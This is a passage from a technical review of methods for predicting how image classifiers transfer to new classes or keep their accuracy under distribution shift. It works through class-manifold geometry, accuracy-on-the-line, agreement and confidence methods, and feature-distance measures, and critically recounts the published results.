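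Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and tested them on five new classes at a time, with a few labelled examples of each. During training, V, the spread within classes relative to the distance between them, fell for both the training classes and the new ones. Networks trained on more classes clustered each new class more tightly and classified the new classes more accurately. But they clustered their training classes more loosely, because a task with more classes is harder to fit.

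The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. The networks that transferred best in these experiments were the least collapsed on their training classes, as in the results of Kornblith and colleagues. Tight clustering of the new classes helped transfer, but measuring it requires images of those classes.

The remaining disagreement is about which tasks each result applies to. Galanti and colleagues assume that old and new classes come from the same population, which is plausible when researchers split one data set in two but not when a network trained on everyday objects classifies skin lesions. They also used only a few examples per class. Even with so few examples, the evidence is mixed. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which more class separation improved accuracy and another in which less separation improved it.

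### CIFAR-10 networks with similar accuracy

In a study presented at ICLR 2026, Chou and colleagues asked whether the geometry of the training classes can rank separately trained networks. They first trained several types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, including ResNets, VGGs and a DenseNet. For each architecture and optimiser (SGD or AdamW), they trained 48 networks, using every combination of four learning rates, four weight-decay strengths and three random seeds. All the networks had more than 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy.

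They then trained linear probes on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. For each architecture and optimiser, they correlated probe accuracy with a long list of measures calculated only from CIFAR-10 images. The results were as follows:

- Three geometric measures, the participation ratio, D_eff and Ψ_eff, predicted probe accuracy well for all the architectures. Higher values of D_eff and Ψ_eff went with better transfer.
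- The numerical rank worked in most cases but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 trained with SGD.
- NC1 and measures of the network's confidence were weaker or less consistent.
- CIFAR-10 test accuracy and simple statistics, such as the share of active units, had weak and inconsistent correlations with transfer.

The geometric measures predicted transfer to new classes about as well when computed on training images as on test images, so they do not need held-out data. The pattern is specific to new classes, since ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor for corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

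A higher D_eff lowers capacity and a higher Ψ_eff raises it, so capacity alone might not show the pattern. Chou and colleagues interpret low values of both measures as a sign that a network relies on a small set of features. They compare this to shortcut learning, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, but they did not test whether the networks with low values relied on such shortcuts.

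This stage has two main weaknesses. The 48 networks in a group represent only 16 combinations of settings, and networks that differ only in their random seed are probably alike, so the significance tests may give p-values that are too low. A correlation could also come mostly from one setting. For example, if a high learning rate both compresses the classes and harms transfer in some other way, D_eff would predict transfer without affecting it.

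Harm from compression should also be easier to find on CIFAR-10, because it has few classes and small images, the conditions under which Harun and colleagues found strong tunnels. They warn against extending results from such data to larger networks and data sets, so the second stage, on ImageNet, matters more for practical use.

### Forecasts for pretrained ImageNet networks

The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights, here called v1 and v2, for many architectures. The v2 weights have higher ImageNet accuracy, usually because of a better training procedure. Someone choosing between them for a new task would normally pick v2.

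Chou and colleagues tested 20 such pairs. They measured D_eff and Ψ_eff on ImageNet validation images, using 100 random pairs of classes. If one set of weights had higher values of both measures, each by more than the sum of the two standard errors, they forecast that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no forecast. They then trained probes on nine data sets covering pets, flowers, food, wild species, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

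The forecasts were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues compare this with 37.22% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy. For example, the v1 weights of a small RegNet, a family of convolutional networks, had a D_eff of 11.4 and an ImageNet accuracy of 77.0%. The v2 weights had a lower D_eff, 9.2, and a higher ImageNet accuracy, 79.7%. On aircraft, the v1 probe reached 40.4% and the v2 probe 23.0%.

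The two percentages seem to cover different comparisons. The study's text mentions forecasts for 15 architectures, but its detailed results list 14, which matches the total of 126 (14 × 9). 67 out of 180 is 37.22%, so that percentage probably covers all 20 architectures (20 × 9). The table shows a recount of the 126 comparisons from the published accuracies, including a rule that always picks v1.

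| Architectures | Comparisons | Forecast right | Always v1 right | ImageNet accuracy right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 72 | 58 | 58 | 14 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| WideResNet | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Vision transformer B/16 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Vision transformer L/16 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision transformer H/14 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 126 | 92 | 85 | 40 |

One comparison for H/14 was a tie, which counts as wrong for every rule. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in 40 of these 126 comparisons (32%), even worse than the published figure suggests. But always choosing v1 was right in 85 (67%), without measuring any geometry.

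The forecast was right in seven more comparisons than that rule, entirely because of WideResNet, the only architecture for which the forecast favoured v2. The 126 comparisons are also far from independent, because eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets and the nine results for each architecture use the same two sets of weights.

The six architectures without a forecast provide some evidence for the measures. If 37.22% does cover all 20 pairs, ImageNet accuracy predicted the winner in 27 of the 54 comparisons for these six, so v1 and v2 won about equally often. Where the forecast favoured v1, v1 won 84 of 117 comparisons, or 72%. The measures may therefore help to identify the architectures for which higher ImageNet accuracy comes with worse transfer. Testing this properly would require many more cases like WideResNet, in which the more accurate weights also have the higher D_eff.

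### Where the forecasts fail

The forecast was wrong on most data sets for two of the three vision transformers. L/16 is the more awkward of the two because it had the largest drop in D_eff of any pair, from 9.6 to 6.5, yet v2 transferred better on five of the nine data sets. A larger difference in D_eff therefore doesn't make a forecast more reliable.

For the transformers, v1 and v2 differ in how much of the network was trained on ImageNet, rather than being older and newer versions of the same training. Both start from a network pretrained on other data, as the names of the weights indicate. For v1, only a linear classifier was then fitted to ImageNet, while for v2 the whole network was fine-tuned. If adapting a representation to ImageNet always harmed transfer, v1 should have transferred clearly better than v2, but it did so only for B/16 and not for the two larger networks.

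Accuracy also varied between data sets. The forecasts were right for all 14 architectures on food and for 13 on flowers, but for only seven on places and four on pets. Kornblith and colleagues found that the pets data set overlaps with ImageNet, which probably explains the poor result there. Excluding pets, the forecasts were right in 88 of 112 comparisons (79%), while always choosing v1 was right in 82 (73%).

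Counting wins also gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. For WideResNet on skin lesions, v1 beat v2 by 79.92% to 79.89%, which counts as much as a 17-point difference on aircraft. Chou and colleagues trained every probe with the same learning rate, which may suit some networks' activations better than others, so some of the differences may reflect how well the probes trained.

The training procedure could also explain part of the pattern. Chou and colleagues mention that label smoothing may be one reason v2 weights are more accurate. In the earlier experiments with nine losses, label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy and class separation but usually made the probes worse. If the v2 weights of several architectures share this or a similar change, those architectures aren't independent tests. Geometry could still be why the change harms transfer, but comparing v1 and v2 can't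 establish this.

D_eff and Ψ_eff have no clear advantage over other geometric measures. Chou and colleagues repeated the forecasts with NC1, the numerical rank, the participation ratio and the average distance within classes, alone and in pairs. The success rates ranged from 62% to 76%, and some alternatives did slightly better than D_eff with Ψ_eff. A measure yields a forecast only when its own difference is large enough, so these percentages may cover different sets of architectures.

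The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline comparison suggests. Among networks of one architecture, unusually compressed training classes suggest that a frozen representation may transfer poorly, and higher ImageNet accuracy does not guarantee good transfer. The evidence does not show that D_eff and Ψ_eff are the best measures of compression, or that using them to choose between pretrained weights works much better than simply preferring v1.

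The practical benefit is smaller still if the user can fine-tune the whole network. When Chou and colleagues did this on flowers and cars, both sets of weights reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

### High dimension in untrained networks

Chou and colleagues link higher-dimensional class manifolds to better transfer, but only among networks that have already learned useful features and have similar accuracy on their training classes. The link does not hold for all networks, because a network with random weights also has class manifolds of very high dimension but transfers badly.

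The restriction makes sense because dimension counts directions of variation regardless of what they represent. In an untrained network, many of these directions mix brightness, position and background in ways that help little with recognising objects. Training removes some of this variation and builds features that separate the classes, so a fall in dimension at this stage can accompany better transfer. Once the network separates its training classes well, further compression is more likely to remove differences that only another task needs. The best dimension for transfer is therefore probably intermediate, and it may depend on the new task.

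The similarity in accuracy is essential. Without it, a poorly trained network could look promising simply because its manifolds have a high dimension. The first stage met this condition fairly well. In the second stage, the two sets of weights differed by 1.2 to 4.0 points in ImageNet accuracy, which is small compared with the difference between a trained and an untrained network.

Networks also need to have the same architecture to be compared by D_eff. MobileNet with v1 weights had a higher D_eff than the B/16 transformer (13.1 compared with 9.6), but its probe reached only 72.8% on food, while the transformer's reached 94.0%.

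All these experiments use images or video. Chou and colleagues call extending their approach to language models an open challenge, and suggest starting by identifying how these models fail. The closest language study they cite, by Victoria Li and colleagues, predicts behaviour on unfamiliar data from patterns of attention instead of class manifolds. A language model that predicts the next token has no obvious equivalent of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so researchers would first have to decide which inputs belong in the same manifold.

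## Predicting accuracy on shifted data with the same classes

In a label-preserving shift, a network keeps its original classifier, so anyone with labels for the changed inputs can count its errors. Predicting its accuracy before those labels exist is harder, and doing so from measurements on the training distribution requires some assumption about how the inputs will change.

### Two networks with identical representations

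Suppose each photograph of a cat or a dog has two features, the animal's shape and the background. Each feature is +1 if it is typical of cats and −1 if it is typical of dogs. In the training distribution, every cat is on a sofa and every dog is on grass, so both features always match the label. Network A responds only to the shape and network B only to the background. Each has one hidden unit, whose activation on training photographs is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs.

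The two networks have the same training accuracy, the same test accuracy and the same representation of every image, so any geometric measure calculated from these representations has the same value for both. If 30% of the animals appear on the other background after a shift, network A still classifies every image correctly, but network B's accuracy falls to 70%.

A measure that also used the weights could distinguish the two networks, but the weights don't show which one will do better. If the backgrounds stayed reliable and the new photographs showed unusual breeds, network B would be more accurate.

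Training is underspecified when it can produce several different models with similar test accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* to explain why such models can perform differently after a shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that changing the random seed alone can produce these differences on some datasets.

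Unlabelled images from the new distribution are of limited help. In the example, they would show that shape and background now disagree in 30% of photographs, but not which of the two matches the true label. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that knowing the full training distribution and the full distribution of new inputs is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy. Doing so also requires assumptions that fix the probability of each label given the new input.

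Two common assumptions make it possible to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels. Under covariate shift, each input keeps the same label probabilities, and the new inputs are all of kinds that could occur in training. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. The two assumptions can give different estimates for the same data. Suppose a classifier labels every animal with pointed ears a cat and every other animal a dog, and 90% of cats and 40% of dogs have pointed ears. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, its accuracy is 75%. If 80% of the animals in the new data have pointed ears, its accuracy is 72.5% under covariate shift but 84% under label shift, and the unlabelled data can't show which is correct.

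### Accuracy on the line

Many real shifts are much more regular than this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared accuracy before and after a shift for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. The table shows how well the line fitted.

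| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
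| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues found that varying the hyperparameters, the length of training or the number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1, another rebuilt test set. A network with 90% accuracy on the original test set should therefore reach about 80.6% on the new one, and one with 95% should reach about 87.9%.

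A geometric measure that only predicts test accuracy will also appear to predict accuracy after the shift, so a fair test must measure how much it improves on predictions from test accuracy alone. Among similar networks, there is probably more room for improvement than the R² values suggest, because the models in the table cover a wide range of accuracies, which raises R². Someone choosing between finished networks usually compares a few with nearly the same accuracy.

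A simple model shows how a line can arise. Suppose the inputs of two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weight vector θ has an accuracy of

Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖)

Now suppose the shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. The accuracy becomes

Φ([αθ·μ + βθ·Δ] / γσ‖θ‖)

In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the term with Δ shrinks roughly as 1/√d. This leaves a line through the origin whose slope, α/γ, is the same for every linear classifier.

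The argument fails if the shift is related to the classifier. For example, an adversary might choose Δ to harm particular models, or the pretraining data might contain information about the shift. The argument can also fail if the covariance of the inputs changes shape. Miller and colleagues tested this second condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent across pixels and had equal variance in each, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

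### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a set of microscope images for detecting tumour tissue. The shifted images come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their samples. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original distribution had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital.

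Teney and colleagues found that the relationship on this dataset can even reverse. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it at the new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they trained classifiers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed those in each set to rely on different features.

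The same reversal can occur in the example of cats and dogs if neither feature is perfect. Suppose shape matches the label in 95% of photographs before and after the shift, while the background matches it in 98% before and 60% after. The network that uses the background is then 3 points more accurate than the one that uses shape on the original test set, and 35 points less accurate on the shifted one.

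Earlier studies may have missed such cases because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the reversal disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy before the shift and widely varying accuracy after it.

The penalty was designed to produce unusual classifiers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common reversals are among ordinary models. But Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets with standard training methods, and found reversals to some extent in four. One was Waterbirds, which tests whether a classifier relies on the background instead of the bird. Choosing when to stop training by accuracy on the original distribution led to worse accuracy after the shift.

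### Agreement and confidence on unlabelled images

To use the line for prediction, one needs its slope and intercept, and estimating these normally requires labelled images from the new distribution. Baek and colleagues avoided this by using agreement, the share of images on which two networks predict the same class. Agreement needs no labels. When accuracies before and after a shift fell on a line, agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. The simplest version of their method works as follows:

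1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled images from the original distribution.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the original images and on the shifted ones.
3. Transform the agreements with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line through them.
4. Use this line to convert each network's original accuracy into a prediction for the shifted images.

For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. It predicts 88.6% accuracy for a network with 95% test accuracy, while the line fitted to the accuracies themselves predicts 87.9%.

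Garg and colleagues developed a rival method, average thresholded confidence, that works with a single network. It sets a confidence threshold using held-out images from the original distribution. If the network misclassifies 8% of these images, the threshold is set so that the network's confidence is below it on 8% of them. The predicted error after the shift is the share of new images on which confidence is below the same threshold. If that share is 20%, the predicted accuracy is 80%.

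The table compares the two methods. It uses a refined version of the agreement method that also accounts for how much each network agrees with the others. Errors are average differences between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shifted data | R² of the accuracy line | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Error, agreement method | Error, confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
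| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.738 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

Both methods work well when the linear relationship holds and much less well when it does not. An advantage of the agreement method is that users can check without labels whether the agreements form a line, which warns them when its predictions may be unreliable. The method needs at least three networks, but these can be snapshots of one network at different stages of training. With snapshots, its accuracy predictions were off by an average of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

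The agreement method fails if all the networks make the same mistake. If every network in the collection used the background to recognise cats and dogs, they would agree on every photograph before and after the shift, so the method would predict no loss of accuracy even though 30% of their predictions were wrong. The confidence method would also fail if the networks were as confident about animals on the wrong background as on the usual one.

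### Generalisation measures on 12,000 networks

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) adapted the approach of the 2019 study of forty measures to shifted data. They trained about 12,000 networks on three datasets, each divided into several environments. In RotatedMNIST, the environments are handwritten digits rotated by different angles. In VLCS, they are photographs from different collections, and in PACS, they are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

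Vedantam and colleagues trained each network on some of the environments and tested it on the others. For each choice of training environments, they drew 100 random combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and, for the larger networks, dropout. They calculated the measures from half of the images in each new environment, without using the labels, and found the true error on the other half.

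The table shows rank correlations with the error in the new environments, averaged over the conditions. The last two columns are for regressions that combine a measure with the error on held-out images from the training environments. One regression uses the same coefficients for all environments, and the other fits separate coefficients for each.

| Measure | Alone | With held-out error, same coefficients | With held-out error, separate coefficients |
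|---|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out images from the training environments | 0.712 | – | – |
| Entropy of predictions on new images | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Entropy of predictions on training images | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Sensitivity of the output to the input | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Path norm | 0.390 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| Feature distance, Gaussian kernel | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
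| Divergence between old and new features | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.753 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Feature distance, means and covariances | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

Entropy measures a network's uncertainty and is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. Fisher alignment compares the weight changes that most affect the output on old images with those that most affect it on new images. The two feature distances and the divergence compare the distributions of representations for old and new images, which makes them the most geometric measures in the table.

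Entropy on new images was the only measure that predicted better than ordinary held-out error overall, and only because of the rotated digits, where its correlation was 0.853 compared with 0.744 for held-out error. Held-out error was the better predictor on VLCS (0.625 against 0.557) and PACS (0.732 against 0.662). The sensitivity measure was even less consistent, with a correlation of 0.83 on the rotated digits and about zero on the other two datasets.

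The geometric distances predicted little by themselves, but several measures combined with held-out error predicted better than held-out error alone. The improvements are largest in the last column, where separate coefficients are fitted for each environment. That column is the least useful for prediction, because fitting those coefficients requires other networks whose errors in that environment are already known. With the same coefficients everywhere, the distance between means and covariances raised the correlation only from 0.712 to 0.733.

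Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Vedantam and colleagues used the true errors to choose the best measure to report from each family and to reverse signs where necessary to make the correlations positive.

### Why a large distance can be harmless

The weak result for divergence is surprising because an established theory is built on it. Ben-David and colleagues proved bounds of the form

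error on new data ≤ error on old data + divergence + λ

The divergence is high if a classifier can easily tell old representations from new ones. λ is the lowest combined error on old and new data that any single classifier could achieve with these representations.

Vedantam and colleagues found that λ was usually small, so a single classifier could use the representations to work well on both environments. But the divergence was large, which made the bounds loose. Computing λ requires labels from the new environment. Without it, the correlation between the bound and the true error fell from about 0.5 to about 0.15 for two of the three versions they tested, and from 0.215 to 0.027 for the third.

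The earlier example of cats and dogs shows why. The cats lie around (3, 3) and the dogs around (9, 3), and the network separates them at z₁ = 6. Suppose new lighting adds 10 to the vertical unit for every photograph. The line z₂ = 8 then perfectly separates the old photographs from the new ones, so the divergence is as high as possible, but the boundary at z₁ = 6 still classifies every animal correctly. If the lighting added 10 to the horizontal unit instead, the clouds would move just as far, but perpendicular to the boundary rather than parallel to it. The network would then classify every cat as a dog, and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

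### Corrupted CIFAR-10 images

Chou and colleagues also tested whether the geometry that predicted transfer to new classes could predict accuracy on corrupted images of the original classes. They used networks of five architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and reported results for six corruptions: Gaussian noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Test accuracy on clean images was the best predictor, but it did not always work. The geometric measures showed different patterns for different corruptions. Compressed class manifolds were linked to poor performance on new classes, but not on corrupted images. Miller and colleagues had also found that the type of corruption matters a great deal, with fog giving one of the best linear fits between clean and corrupted accuracy and Gaussian noise one of the worst.

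This difference between the two kinds of shift makes sense because extra variation within classes can help a new linear probe, but when the original boundary stays fixed, it helps only if it keeps corrupted images on the correct side. The shape of the clouds formed by clean images' representations does not show how far noise or fog will move a representation, or in which direction. Chou and colleagues leave robustness to corruption as an open question.

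### Distances between feature distributions

Measuring the shifted images themselves removes part of this problem. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, predicted a network's accuracy from the distance between its penultimate representations of the training images and of the new ones. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares means and covariance matrices:

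FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

To turn the distance into a predicted accuracy, Deng and Zheng created many artificial test sets from one labelled set. They replaced the background of every image, then applied three of six changes, such as rotation or altered brightness. Because the labels stayed the same, they could measure the network's accuracy on each artificial set. They made 3,000 sets for a classifier of handwritten digits and 1,600 for a classifier of ordinary photographs. In both cases, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91.

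Predictions for real datasets were less reliable. The table compares a straight line fitted to the artificial sets with a rule that counts a prediction as correct if the network's confidence is above 0.7. The values are accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | True accuracy | Predicted from distance | Predicted from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.46 | 26.28 | 10.09 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.08 | 50.14 | 43.60 |
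| Pascal (photographs) | 86.13 | 83.87 | 88.34 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.40 | 79.77 | 93.28 |

The distance predicted accuracy better than the confidence rule on digits, but worse on photographs. The confidence rule also depends on a well-chosen threshold. At 0.9, its prediction for Pascal dropped to 78.61%. Deng and Zheng also trained a small neural network on the distance, the means and a summary of the covariances, so the predictor had information about the direction of the shift as well as its size.

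Like divergence, the Fréchet distance (FD) does not account for the direction of a shift, which can affect accuracy. In the example of changed lighting, moving the clouds by 10 units leaves their covariances unchanged, so FD is 100 whether they move vertically or horizontally. However, accuracy is 100% in one case and 50% in the other.

The correlation of −0.91 is compatible with the weak results for feature distances in the study by Vedantam and colleagues, because the two experiments varied different things. Deng and Zheng kept one network fixed and changed the data, so a larger distance usually meant a more severe version of similar alterations. Vedantam and colleagues compared networks trained with different settings, and a larger Fréchet distance between networks may only mean that one has larger activations.

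Garg and colleagues criticise the need for labelled or artificial shifted sets. The relationship between distance and accuracy can change with the type of shift, so creating suitable examples requires knowing roughly what the shift will be. They also report a real shift on which this approach failed.

### The separation of predicted classes

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure how far apart the classes are in the new data, instead of how far the data have moved. Since the true labels are unknown, they group the images by the network's own predictions. Their dispersion score is

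S = log[Σ nₖ‖mₖ − m‖² / (K − 1)]

where K is the number of classes, nₖ is the number of images that the network assigns to class k, mₖ is the mean of their representations, and m is the mean of all the representations. The reasoning is that a shift that makes images harder to classify should also bring the predicted classes closer together.

For the four cats and four dogs, each class mean is 3 units from the overall mean, so S = log(8 × 9), or about 4.28. Suppose that in blurred photographs the class means are half as far apart, at (4.5, 3) and (7.5, 3), with the same spread within each class. One cat and one dog then cross the boundary at z₁ = 6, and accuracy falls to 75%. When the images are grouped by predicted class, the class means are about 2 units from the overall mean, and S falls to 3.48.

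The harmless change in lighting adds 10 to the vertical unit for every photograph. This moves all the means together, so the score S stays at 4.28, consistent with the unchanged accuracy. However, like the Fréchet distance, the score depends on the scale of the activations. It also grows with the number of images, so test sets should be the same size.

The score's main weakness is that it relies on predicted labels. If a shift moves every cat into the old dog cloud and every dog into the old cat cloud, the two clouds are as far apart as before, so S is still 4.28 even though every prediction is wrong. This would happen with Network B in the first example if all the backgrounds were swapped. The score can therefore detect images that the network separates poorly, but not images that it confidently assigns to the wrong class.

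### Gratings in the visual cortex

Dimension and curvature may be more useful when a task involves a continuous quantity. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex* (2025) examines how neurons in mice respond to gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) at different orientations. A decoder trained on a limited range of orientations could also decode orientations outside that range, and its performance there correlated with the dimension and curvature of the manifold formed by the neurons' responses.

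*Towards Understanding Robust Neural Coding Through Representational Geometry*, a doctoral thesis by Ye (2026), describes the same kind of experiment, and its results support the hypothesis that lower-dimensional and straighter manifolds generalise better. PredNet, an artificial network trained to predict the next video frame, also developed representations with low dimension and low curvature, and these generalised better to new conditions.

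Chou and colleagues found the opposite for new classes, where they linked higher dimension to better transfer, but the decoder's task there is different. A linear decoder can extend a straight line beyond the range it was trained on. If the representations lie on a circle, a decoder that follows the circle's initial direction is accurate at first but increasingly underestimates the angle as the circle curves. At 90 degrees around the circle, its estimate would be only about 57 degrees.

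A grating looks the same after half a turn, so its representations must form a closed loop, and the manifold cannot be straight throughout. Low curvature can therefore help only over part of the range. The held-out orientations are new values of a familiar quantity, so they do not exactly fit either of the two main kinds of shift. The result is a reason to test curvature on tasks such as estimating position or angle, but it does not show that straighter or lower-dimensional manifolds help a network classify corrupted photographs.
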